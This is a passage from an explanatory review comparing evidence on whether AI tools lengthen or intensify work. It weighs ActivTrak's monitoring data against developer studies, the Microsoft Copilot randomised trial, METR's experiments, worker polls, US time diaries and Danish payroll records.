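Jellyfish, which also sells engineering analytics, found that work moved faster. In its data on 200,000 developers, teams with high AI adoption had about twice the output and 24% shorter cycle times, as Platform Engineering (2026) reports. If cycle time includes writing the code, both companies could be right, because faster writing could save more time than slower reviews add. But He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests took 22% longer from first commit to completion, so faster writing doesn't always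 make up for slower reviews.

An earlier study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that open-source developers collaborated less after they got AI. It followed 187,489 developers from 2022 to 2024 and used an eligibility cut-off for free Copilot access to estimate the tool's effect. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that coding rose by 5.4 percentage points, project management fell by 10 points and the number of collaborators dropped by 79.3%. MIT Sloan reports that developers had less need to ask others to review code or resolve problems, which helped the busiest contributors avoid burnout.

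The type of AI may partly explain the contrast with the later studies. A tool that suggests the next few lines of code can save someone from asking a colleague for help, while an agent that writes whole pull requests gives colleagues more to check. Companies may also require reviews that volunteers can skip.

### Agreement and disagreement with ActivTrak

The studies differ in how directly they can test ActivTrak's claims.

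| Study | What it measures | Same people over time? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Messages and after-hours activity | No, averages for all users | The previous year |
| Prodoscore, August 2026 | Unused capacity | No, compares colleagues | Peers in similar roles |
| Demirer and colleagues | Output | Yes | Similar developers a year earlier |
| He and colleagues | Output, signs of longer hours, reviewers' workload | Yes | Colleagues whose AI use didn't change |
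| Heilman and colleagues | Output for the same coding time | Yes | Their own weeks of lighter use |
| *Evolving with AI* | Typing, a sign of intensity | Yes | Non-users |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Mix of tasks, collaboration | Yes | Developers on the other side of the cut-off |
| Xu and colleagues | Output and rework | No, follows projects | Projects in other languages |
| Multitudes | Output and out-of-hours commits | Yes | Before the AI rollout |
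| Faros | Parallel tasks, output, delays | No, follows teams | The same teams' quarters of low AI use |

The developer studies partly agree with ActivTrak on working hours. At the company with the doubling goal, the recorded day grew by 40 minutes, which is between the eight-minute and 90-minute gaps ActivTrak found between AI users and non-users. But the developers began doing a larger share of their work off-hours, whereas heavy AI users in ActivTrak's October sample did almost the same share of their work outside scheduled hours as non-users.

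The increase in parallel work that Faros found also fits ActivTrak's finding that AI users have less focus time. Neither company measured concentration directly, and Faros' figures are for teams, so this is weaker support than a second study of individuals' focus time would be.

The clearest disagreement is over freed capacity. ActivTrak wrote in March that it had found no evidence of any, but at the company studied by He and colleagues, pull requests per active day rose by almost 80% while active days rose by only 8%. Developers could apparently produce more in a day, and much of that capacity went into new features and bug fixes. Compared with ActivTrak's own data, these findings better support Mauch's argument that people fill freed time with other work. However, these developers had been told to double their output and may not be typical.

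The records also conflict on communication. ActivTrak's adopters spent much more time in chat, while Hoffmann's developers worked with far fewer people. These are different measures, and someone can spend more time chatting with fewer colleagues. The developer studies didn't measure email time, and Microsoft didn't separate AI users from other employees, so none of these records confirms that adopting AI doubles the time people spend on email.

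## Randomised trials of AI at work

During the early rollout of its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in 2023 and 2024, Microsoft let each company buy at most 300 licences. Dozens of large firms agreed to hand out some of theirs by lottery, so researchers could fairly compare people who got Copilot with colleagues who didn't. People offered Copilot in the lottery spent about 12% less time on email than they would have without it, whereas ActivTrak's adopters spent 104% more time on email after they took up AI.

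### What a lottery fixes

If someone is promoted around the time they start using ChatGPT, AI can look like the cause of extra email that came from the promotion. A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so about as many newly promoted people are in the group without it (the control group) as in the group with it (the treatment group), and their email grows in both. Subtracting one group's change from the other's cancels out the effect of promotions, along with the effects of causes that nobody recorded.

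*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese company Alibaba that shows how useful a control group is. The company took 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year's experience and randomly gave about half of them a box of AI-written suggestions. The test ran for four weeks from 23 January 2024 and, unlike the four weeks before it, included the Lunar New Year holiday. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed up the effects of AI and the holiday. The control group worked through the same holiday, so comparing the two groups avoids this problem.

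Chance can still put more new managers in one group than the other, but this imbalance is likely to be smaller in a larger trial.

Researchers also run randomised experiments in laboratories. According to *AI and jobs*, these are better at isolating a mechanism, while workplace experiments better capture how people behave in their jobs. A laboratory experiment can show that ChatGPT helps someone write a press release faster, but not what they would do at work with the time saved.

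Some workplace trials aren't randomised. Britain's Department for Business and Trade issued 1,000 Copilot licences in late 2024, but about 70% went to volunteers, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. Staff were largely satisfied, but the department found no evidence of productivity gains. Volunteers may have had more work than their colleagues or may have liked new software, so comparing them with everyone else brings back the selection problem.

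### The Copilot trial

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. A lottery gave 3,684 of them a Copilot licence and left 3,453 without one. Firms started the trial between September 2023 and April 2024, and the researchers tracked their workers for up to 24 weeks afterwards.

The data came from Microsoft's records of activity in Outlook, Teams and Word. These began at least four months before any firm handed out licences, so the researchers could check whether the lottery had produced similar groups. Before the licences were handed out, the treatment group spent 11.6 hours a week on email and the control group 11.7.

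The firms chose which employees entered the lottery, mostly analysts, project managers and other early- to mid-career office workers. They didn't require anyone to use Copilot. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The lottery limits how much this conflict of interest could affect the results, although the researchers still chose which measures to publish.

#### Being offered Copilot and using it

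The most reliable comparison is between everyone offered a licence and everyone else, whether or not they used the tool. Economists call the difference in outcomes the **intention-to-treat effect**. This comparison keeps the randomly assigned groups intact, but it includes the 10% of licence holders who never opened the tool.

Dropping those people would undo the lottery, because workers who choose to use Copilot may have more email than those who don't. Researchers instead scale up the effect of the offer:

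effect of using = effect of being offered ÷ difference in the share of users between the two groups.

Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* summarises the latest version of the paper. In the second half of the trial, being offered Copilot cut email time by about 1.4 hours a week, and using it cut email time by about two hours. The share of people using Copilot must therefore have been about 70 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group (1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7). Since 80% of the treatment group used Copilot, roughly 10% of the control group must have used it too.

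The paper's successive versions show that the estimated effect of using Copilot depends heavily on who counts as a user. The table also includes a companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which measured only the time people spent reading email.

| Version | Email measure | Effect of being offered Copilot, per week | Effect of using it, per week | Who counts as a user |
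|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion paper, January 2025 | Time reading messages | −12 min (7%) | −31 min (18%) | People who used it at least weekly |
| Dillon and colleagues, April 2025 | Time on email | −1.4 h | −3 h (25%) | People who "used the tool" |
| Dillon and colleagues, May 2025 | Outlook sessions | −1.3 h (11%) | −3.6 h (31%) | People who used it in at least half the weeks |
| Latest version | Time in Outlook | −1.4 h (12%) | −2 h (17%) | The 80% of the treatment group who used it |

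The May version attributed the entire time saving to regular users, so its estimate of 3.6 hours was too high if occasional users also saved time. The effect of the offer is the safer number because it hardly changed from April onwards.

#### Meetings, documents and evenings

Workers used Copilot most in Teams, where it can summarise meetings, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. The number of documents they completed didn't change significantly either. Workers finished co-authored documents sooner, perhaps because Copilot helped them keep up with each other's edits.

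Work outside normal hours fell slightly. In the latest version, people offered Copilot spent about 15 minutes less a week in the measured applications outside their usual working day, a drop of 9%. Dillon and colleagues estimate a reduction of about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) for those who used it. By contrast, He and colleagues found that the off-hours share of software developers' activity rose after they adopted AI. But the developers' employer had told them to double their output, while the firms in the Copilot trial had set no such goal.

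The researchers also found no clear change in the number of tasks people did or the kinds of work they took on. This is some evidence that AI does not quickly add to workloads, but the estimates for documents are imprecise because fewer than half of the participants used Word regularly. In the May version, the results for time in Word are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of nearly a fifth.

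### Why ActivTrak found the opposite

Copilot cut the typical user's email time in the trial from 11.7 hours a week to a little under ten. A 104% increase would have raised it to almost 24 hours, and chance can't explain a gap that size. In the May version, the margin of error for the effect of being offered Copilot runs from roughly 55 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes saved.

**The design** is the most obvious difference. ActivTrak compared people with their own past, while the trial compared them with colleagues over the same months. In principle, both results could be true of the same people if their email was growing quickly for other reasons. But to end up 104% higher despite a 17% saving from AI, email would have had to grow by about 146% without it:

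2.04 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 2.46.

A general rise in email can't explain that much growth in half a year, though job changes or the way ActivTrak averaged its results might.

**The study period** explains little of the difference between the two results. Both studies covered about six months after people got AI, and the trial took place during the years when ActivTrak's adopters were starting. Some of those adopters started as late as 2025 and had better tools, but there is no obvious reason why that would turn a time saving into a doubling of time spent.

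Differences between the people studied may explain more of the gap between the results. Participants in the trial spent about 2 hours 20 minutes of each working day on email, so they had a lot of time to save. ActivTrak's adopters may have started with far less. Copilot saved the average user in the trial 24 minutes a day, but it couldn't save that much for someone who spends only ten minutes a day on email.

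**The tool** also differed. Copilot works inside Outlook, where it can summarise a long thread or pick out the messages that need an answer. ChatGPT, the most used tool in ActivTrak's data, is typically opened in a separate window and may help people more with writing messages than with getting through an inbox. In the trial, workers with Copilot answered about as many email conversations as those without it. The May version doesn't count the new conversations workers started, so its results don't rule out that AI leads people to send more.

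Both groups in the trial could use ChatGPT. Microsoft reports that in many of its Copilot studies, control group members used AI even though they weren't supposed to. The trial therefore measured what Copilot added to whatever AI people already had. If ChatGPT had increased everyone's email, the comparison would not have shown it.

ActivTrak counts time spent prompting Copilot inside Outlook as email, which could make email time appear to grow. The trial's Outlook measure would generally include that prompting too, yet Outlook time still fell. This weakens prompting as an explanation for ActivTrak's result.

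#### What counts as email time

In the trial, an email session starts when someone opens a message and can last until they go 15 minutes without opening another. Suppose an accountant reads one email at 10:00, works in Excel, and reads another from 10:12 to 10:13. The trial may record 13 minutes of email. ActivTrak would record only the time Outlook was the active window, which could be two minutes.

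This helps explain why the trial found 11.7 hours of email a week while the companion paper found only 2.8 hours of reading. It also means people could lower their recorded email time by checking their inbox in batches, even if they read just as much. Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot users did start batching their email.

Reading time also fell, by 7% among people offered Copilot. Some of that reading may have moved to Copilot's separate chat window, where people could ask what a message said instead of opening it. Still, email time fell on both the broad and narrow measures, so the choice of measure doesn't explain ActivTrak's rise.

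The definition matters more for focus. In the trial, people offered Copilot gained 1.4 hours a week of "concentration time", about 17 minutes a day, whereas AI users in ActivTrak's data lost 23 minutes of focus time a day. But the trial counted any half-hour of the working day without Outlook as concentration, even if the person spent it switching between Teams, Excel and ChatGPT. ActivTrak would count much of that switching as multitasking. Copilot users probably had fewer interruptions from email, but the trial doesn't show that they had fewer overall.

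The trial also doesn't test ActivTrak's 145% rise in chat, because its published results cover email, meetings and documents but not time spent in chat.

For office workers with a lot of email, the trial is much better evidence than ActivTrak's study, because it separates the effect of AI from the reasons people adopt it. AI could still increase email for other workers or with other tools.

#### The missing 17 minutes

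The 1.4 hours a week is an average over everyone offered a licence, and comes to about 17 minutes per working day. The trial doesn't show how people used that time. They didn't spend measurably more time in meetings or Word, but the researchers could see activity only in Microsoft's applications. An engineer might have used the time to work in design software or call a supplier, and someone else might have taken a longer break.

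In a survey, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found signs that people keep some of the time AI saves them by working fewer active hours when their output targets are fixed. The Copilot trial can't confirm this because it didn't measure total working hours or breaks. A 12% fall in email time could mean a shorter day, a calmer one, or one in which other work replaced email.

### METR's experiments with developers

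Other workplace trials have mostly measured output in a single occupation. Dillon and colleagues' companion paper cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which software developers with GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The developers could have done this in the same hours or by working longer, so the figure alone doesn't show whether their work became more intense.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how long 16 experienced open-source developers took to complete 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer was allowed to use AI. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The AI tools used in the trial are now long out of date.

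METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers returning from the first study (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 newcomers (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes AI probably sped up the developers by more than this, because the experiment no longer captured the work where AI helped most.

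The problem was that developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

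Random assignment can't correct for tasks left out of a trial. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other six. If the developer submits only those six, the trial will show that AI saves no time.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, estimated that AI sped up the submitted tasks by 6% overall, but by 12% for those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers were most likely to hold back tasks like these, so the difference hints at how much the missing tasks affect the overall estimate.

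Measuring time also became harder. Some developers set an AI agent to work on one task and did something unrelated while they waited, so they struggled to report how long each task had taken. If someone spends an hour writing one feature while an agent builds another, METR could reasonably count that as one hour of work or two.

Some participants told METR that they did other work while supervising an agent, which may be more informative about work intensity than the speedup. A developer who works this way fits more into each hour and may find it more tiring, even if every task takes less time. This resembles the rise in parallel work that Faros found in its records of software teams. But METR's evidence for it is limited to these participants' accounts, and the experiment didn't measure fatigue or the length of their workday.

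METR is considering several other designs. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or set the tasks itself so that developers can't hold any back. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, although people unwilling to give up AI would be even less likely to join. Meanwhile, it has turned partly to questionnaires. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but it gave several reasons to doubt the size of such estimates.

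### Colleagues, managers and time

Most of these trials ended before employers had much chance to respond by raising targets or leaving vacancies unfilled, which might take months. Alibaba's trial lasted four weeks, long enough to see whether agents handled chats differently, since the average participant had about 430. In one of the GitHub Copilot experiments, the comparison ended when the control group got access, soon after the treatment group began using the tool in larger numbers.

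The Copilot trial lasted longer, but the typical worker with a licence had just one close colleague who also had one. A manager could hardly shorten the weekly meeting because one person had an automatic summary, or expect twice as many reports from a worker who had been randomly given a licence. Dillon and colleagues concluded that people changed what they could change alone, such as how they handled email, but not what needed their colleagues' agreement.

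Those limits could hide effects in either direction. Once everyone has AI, a team might cancel some of its meetings, or its manager might notice the free time and assign more work. The Copilot trial mostly shows what happens before anyone makes such decisions.

Trials of individuals can also miss extra work created for other people. Suppose one member of a team of ten saves 17 minutes a day with Copilot, but writes longer messages that take each of the nine others an extra two minutes a day to read. The team loses a minute a day overall. The trial would record a saving of 17 minutes, or 19 if it used those colleagues as the control group.

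There is some evidence that this didn't happen. Dillon and colleagues detected no harm to the coworkers of people with Copilot. In the May version, email savings were also no smaller for people whose close colleagues were more likely to have Copilot. But even in that group, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had a licence, so the trial can't show what happens when a whole department drafts its email with AI.

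#### Randomising whole teams

To find out whether AI intensifies work, researchers would need to give it to randomly chosen teams and track hours and workload in all teams, with and without AI, for a year or more. No such workplace trial appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

*Too Late to Prune* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 450 students at a Chinese university, who worked in teams of three. The experiment randomly varied access to generative AI between teams. Team members communicated only through the experiment's chat system, and experts scored their ideas, mainly for creativity and feasibility. The experiment wasn't designed to measure effects on workload, since the students had no manager to raise their targets and no other work to fill the time they saved.

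It does show why such trials are difficult. When a lottery assigns whole teams, the ability to detect an effect depends more on the number of teams than on the number of people. With 30 teams in each group, the researchers expected to detect reliably only differences of about 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how much results normally vary) or more. The effect on email of being offered Copilot was about 0.19 standard deviations across individual workers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but an employer trying to detect a change that small would probably need far more than 60 teams, or detailed records of how each team worked before the trial.

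## Surveys, time diaries and official records

Surveys and government records cover more jobs and longer periods than the randomised trials, but they vary in how well they measure time. Most polls collect people's impressions, often of the past year, while time diaries record what people did the previous day. Payroll records contain the hours employers reported, so they don't depend on employees' memories.

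### Polls by companies

Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI for work. Among these users, 46% said expectations of how much they should handle had risen since they started using AI, and 5% said expectations had fallen.

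This is evidence about workload, which ActivTrak's software doesn't record, but it doesn't show that people worked longer. When the pollsters asked what users did with the time AI saved them, 39% said they finished work earlier and 26% said they used it for additional tasks. "Finished earlier" could mean that they ended their workday sooner or that they completed a particular task sooner.

The poll also relied on people's memories of their jobs before AI. A growing company may expect more of everyone, with or without AI, and the published results don't compare AI users with non-users. Hubstaff didn't weight the answers to match the workforce, so its three-percentage-point margin of error covers only random sampling error.

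Jabra, which makes headsets and video-conferencing equipment, surveyed more than 6,000 knowledge workers worldwide. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, October 2026) reported that 85% said they were doing more of at least one type of work than a year earlier. Only 35% said any part of their work had shrunk.

The 85% figure is less striking than it sounds, because people had several chances to report an increase. Tilo lists five types of work, and between 40% and 51% of respondents reported spending more time on each. If people's answers about each type were independent, 96% would have reported at least one increase. Someone who swapped two hours of data entry for two hours of planning also counts toward the 85%, although their total hours stayed the same.

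The comparison with a year earlier doesn't isolate AI's effect either. Jabra split one result by AI use and found that 64% of frequent users said they worked more with colleagues than a year before, compared with 25% of less frequent users. But people in collaborative jobs may use AI more, a problem that also affects ActivTrak's comparisons. Jabra sells meeting equipment, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that "meeting-based collaboration is the work".

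Zoom's research suggests less intensification. Zoom and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed more than 1,000 knowledge workers. *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle, 2026) reports that 76% of those who used AI said it saved them at least 30 minutes a day, and 43% said it saved them an hour or more. Royle wrote that people were using this time for "a real break, not more work".

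The main figure behind that claim is hypothetical. Zoom found that 80% of AI users said they *would* use the time for a genuine break, not that they had taken one. It also found that 70% said AI was helping them step away from their screens, but three-quarters of respondents still ate lunch while working at their desks. Zoom sells AI tools that write up meetings, so it too has an interest in the answer.

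#### Bosses and staff

Managers seem to gain more from AI than their staff do, or at least believe they do. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December that most ordinary workers didn't share their bosses' view.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI, found a similar gap in time savings among 8,989 regular AI users. In its *AI at Work* (2026), 60% of leaders reported saving at least eight hours a week, compared with 52% of managers and 42% of frontline staff, BCG's term for white-collar employees below management. Among frontline users, 66% got little or no guidance on what to do with the time.

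The gap could be real, since a director can save an hour by having AI draft a plan while the analyst who has to check its figures saves nothing. Leaders also have more freedom to leave early when they finish. But they often chose the tools and have to justify the cost, which gives them a reason to overestimate the time they saved.

### Fatigue and checking

AI can make work more tiring without making it longer. In a 2026 study of what it called "AI brain fry", BCG linked intensive oversight of AI tools to mental fatigue, as Burleigh reported in Fortune. Julie Bedard, a co-author, said that people got much more done but felt there were "too many decisions to make". ActivTrak's measure of burnout risk wouldn't detect this fatigue in someone who works short days.

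BCG also found that people who used up to three AI tools reported better productivity, while those who used four or more reported much worse productivity. Like ActivTrak's "sweet spot", this finding compares different people. An employee with four tools may have a more complicated job, or an employer that is making many changes at once. Productivity was also self-reported, and tired people may underrate how much they got done.

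In Hubstaff's poll, 45% of AI users said they spent at least an hour a week reviewing or fixing colleagues' AI output. BambooHR (2026), which sells human-resources software, surveyed more than 1,600 full-time US workers and estimated that they spent 47 working days a year using AI, 20 of them on troubleshooting. That is about 87 minutes of AI use a day, compared with a little over three minutes in ActivTrak's records for 2025. ActivTrak couldn't yet track AI use inside programs such as Outlook, but respondents' inaccurate guesses probably also explain some of the difference.

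By contrast, *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of 1,106 employed US adults by the research group Epoch AI, found that people used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits and heavily reworked or redid only 5%. Both results could be right if people are easily satisfied with their own AI drafts and their colleagues find the mistakes later.

### Gallup's data

Among these polls, Gallup's has the best sample. Gallup recruits its panel by random selection and weights the answers to match the US population, whereas many commercial polls rely on people who sign up to take surveys.

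Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily in August and 32% used it at least a few times a week. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports 13% and 28% from a February survey of 23,717 employees. About two-thirds of employees therefore still use AI rarely or never. AI is unlikely to have changed their workload much, except through its use by colleagues and customers. Polls of computer workers, such as Hubstaff's, cover a minority of the workforce that uses AI heavily.

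In May, 65% of employees at organizations that had implemented AI told Gallup it had a positive effect on their productivity. Only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization works. Neither question covers hours or workload. A nurse who writes up notes faster could report higher productivity whether the time saved goes to seeing two more patients or to leaving on time.

### Estimates of time saved

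In some surveys, people estimate how much time AI saves them. The most careful US estimates come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In a quarterly online survey, they ask people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The answers range from less than one hour to more than four. The economists count non-users as saving no time.

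Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate that AI saved 1.6% of all US work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% a year later. By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used it for work in the previous week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and the saving was still 2.2%. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, each saved an average of

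2.2% ÷ 0.392 ≈ 5.6% of their hours,

or roughly 2 hours 15 minutes in a 40-hour week.

The US Census Bureau asked a similar question in March 2026. According to its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of people who had used AI at work in the last week said it saved them less than an hour, and 31% said one to two hours. Another 15% said three to four hours and 15% said more than four, EconoTimes reports. Taking the middle of each range, and assuming five hours for the top group and zero for everyone else, gives an average of just under two hours.

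Company estimates of the time saved are higher. OpenAI estimates that employees at companies that pay for the business version of ChatGPT save 40 to 60 minutes a day. This figure is the basis for the headline of *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day* (Lichtenberg, April 2026), which reports on an analysis by Goldman Sachs economists.

| Estimate | Who it covers | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| BCG | Regular AI users | At least 8 hours a week for 52% |
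| OpenAI, quoted by Goldman Sachs | Employees at companies with ChatGPT Enterprise | 40–60 minutes a day, or 3 h 20 min to 5 hours a week |
| Zoom | Knowledge workers who use AI | At least 30 minutes a day for 76% |
| Hubstaff | Computer workers who say AI saves them time | At least 1 hour a week for 76%, 4 hours or more for 32% |
| Bick and colleagues | People who used AI for work last week | About 2 h 15 min a week on average |
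| U.S. Census Bureau | People who used AI at work last week | About 2 hours a week on average |

(The two averages at the bottom are calculated from the published figures.)

Some of these differences make sense, because regular users should save more time than someone who tried ChatGPT once last week. But BCG's figure is hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's. More than half of BCG's respondents reported saving at least eight hours, a fifth of a full-time week, while only 15% of the Census Bureau's recent users reported saving more than four.

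Goldman's economists also put the average productivity gain at 23% in academic studies and about 33% in companies' own accounts. Bick and colleagues' data are consistent with gains of that size on AI-assisted work. In the second quarter of 2026, AI assisted 6.3 of every 100 hours worked. If all the savings came from those 6.3 hours, the same work would have taken 8.5 hours without AI, a gain of 35%. The gain across all work is only about 2% because AI assists so little of it.

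These estimates are imprecise because people have to imagine doing last week's work without AI, and the survey records their answers in broad ranges. In an early round, the answers were consistent with AI assisting from 1.3% to 5.4% of all work hours, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*.

#### Why saved time isn't the same as shorter hours

Suppose two paralegals each worked 40 hours a week before AI, and each now reports in a survey that it saves them two hours a week. The first does the same work as before in 38 hours. The second also reviews another contract and still works 40. Both answers are correct, because without AI their current work would take 40 and 42 hours, but only the first paralegal works fewer hours than before.

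In general,

change in hours = time spent on extra work − time saved.

The surveys by Bick and colleagues and the Census Bureau estimate how much time AI saves. Someone who saves two hours a week with AI can still work longer than before if extra work takes up more than those two hours. These estimates therefore neither support nor contradict ActivTrak's claim that AI adds to people's work.

### Time diaries

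A time diary measures hours more directly. For the American Time Use Survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics interviews people about everything they did the previous day, including work at home in the evening. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) analysed diaries from 124,385 people between 2004 and 2023. They left out the technology sector to focus on industries that use AI rather than invent it.

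The diaries don't record whether anyone used AI, so the researchers estimated how relevant AI was to each person's occupation:

1. They took the list of tasks for each occupation from a US government database.
2. For the years up to 2023, they had a language model rate how closely those tasks matched about 9,000 influential AI patents. To study the effect of ChatGPT, they used an existing score based on a language model's judgement of which tasks ChatGPT could help with.
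3. They ranked the occupations from least to most exposed to AI, on a scale of 1 to 100.
4. They tested whether people in more exposed occupations worked longer, allowing for differences such as age, education, industry and state.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, each step up the scale was associated with another 0.075 hours of work a week. An occupation three-quarters of the way up the scale is 50 steps above one a quarter of the way up, which corresponds to another 3.75 hours a week (50 × 0.075).

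| Comparison | Extra work per week for the more exposed occupation |
|---|---|
| Change from 2022 to 2023 | 3.75 hours |
| Difference between occupations, 2004–2023 | 2.25 hours |
| As exposure changed within the same occupation, 2004–2023 | 1.15 hours |

The last two rows cover a much wider range of technology than chatbots, since the patents include handwriting recognition, text auto-completion and video doorbells.

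Leisure fell by about as much as work rose. Over the longer period, people in exposed occupations cut back on activities such as socialising and relaxing, but not on watching television or playing video games. After ChatGPT's release, work increased only in occupations where people had typically worked less than 45 hours a week.

Emory Business' *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (2025), an article from the business school where Jiang works, says the study found that people work 3.5 hours longer when they move to a job with high exposure to AI. The study can't show this because each person answered the survey only once, so the researchers didn't observe anyone changing jobs or taking up AI.

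#### Exposure isn't use

The main objection is that an occupation's exposure to AI is only a rough guide to who uses it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared several exposure scores with the AI use that workers reported in 2025 and 2026. The best score explained 53% of the differences in AI use between occupations. One widely used score predicted that 54% of receptionists would use AI, but only 8% did. It predicted 20% for construction equipment operators, but the actual share was 61%.

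Occupation also explained less than a fifth of the variation in whether individuals used AI. Bick and colleagues didn't test the two scores used in the diary study, but those also rely on task descriptions and could have similar errors.

Random errors in the scores would usually hide an effect of AI rather than create one. A more serious problem is that exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. They tend to be office jobs, and some can be done from home. The researchers allowed for changes that affected a whole industry or state, but not for those that affected only the office jobs within it. If a hospital changed its rules on remote work in 2023, its billing clerks' hours might have changed while its nurses' hours didn't.

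The size of the effect is also suspicious. In the third quarter of 2024, only 28% of employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week, and the share was probably lower in 2023. Suppose that in 2023 the share of users was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation. For average hours to rise by 3.75 a week, each additional user would have had to work 15 hours longer:

3.75 ÷ 0.25 = 15.

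Employers might also have started expecting more of people who didn't use AI, but a change that large within a year of ChatGPT's release seems unlikely.

The increase was, however, larger in states where people searched more for ChatGPT in the month after its release, which fits an effect of AI better than a general change in office work. But people in those states may also have had different jobs. Diaries from 2024 and 2025 would be a better test, because if AI was the cause, the gap between more and less exposed occupations should have kept growing as more people used it.

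### Danish payroll records

Denmark has data on both AI use and hours for the same people. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of their hours and earnings, which began well before ChatGPT's release.

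The researchers compared people who had used AI chatbots with similar people in the same occupation who hadn't, before and after November 2022. They found no effect on recorded hours or earnings, with a margin of error that rules out average effects larger than 2%. In Denmark's usual 37-hour week, 2% is about 44 minutes, or nine minutes a day. According to ActivTrak's October report, the gap between AI users' and non-users' workdays was 48 to 90 minutes.

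An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Slashdot's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 1%. The 2026 version is slightly less precise but reaches the same conclusion. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day saw no change in earnings that the researchers could attribute to AI.

The earnings data also show that simple comparisons of AI users and non-users can be misleading. In 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than comparable non-users without such encouragement, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT, so it is not evidence that AI raised their pay. The longer workdays that ActivTrak found among AI users could also predate their use of AI.

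#### What people did with the time

In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they moved the time they saved to other tasks at work. About 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. People could give more than one answer. These results fit the stable hours in the payroll records, but they conflict with the impression from Zoom's poll that most people spend the time on breaks. The Danish survey is better evidence because it covers what people had actually done.

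At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users also reported that chatbots had created new work for them, with about 5% doing more of the same tasks and 8% taking on new ones. At workplaces that encouraged AI use or provided tools or training, about 17% of users took on new tasks. Around a third of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI's output or making sure people used AI properly. Another quarter was fitting AI into existing systems, such as teaching a coding assistant about a particular project.

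AI also created work for people who didn't use it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and dealing with their students' use of it. A before-and-after study like ActivTrak's would miss these teachers, since they never adopted AI.

#### Limits of the records

The Danish study is the strongest evidence here on paid hours, but it is weaker evidence on work intensity, which can rise while hours stay the same. The tax authorities compile the register, so it probably also misses a salaried employee's unpaid evening email, which a time diary would record. The Danish and American results could both be right if the extra work is mostly unpaid, although the difference in size would still need explaining.

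The study isn't a randomised trial, so the researchers couldn't rule out that something else changed for AI users after 2022. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents that can work on their own for hours became common. Researchers can learn more about how people experience that kind of change from fieldwork inside companies, such as the Berkeley study.

### National hours and productivity

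If AI were making work much longer or shorter for most people, national statistics should eventually show it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the average US private-sector employee worked a little over 34 hours a week in 2024 and 2025, and this changed very little over the two years. Output per hour, the usual measure of productivity, grew by more than 2% in 2024.

Neither figure is strong evidence about AI, because AI's effect so far is probably small compared with the effects of other changes. The share of work hours that AI saved rose from 1.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later. If people had used all the additional time saved to produce output of average value, productivity growth would have been about 0.4 percentage points higher. A recession, an investment boom or a shift between industries can easily have a larger effect.

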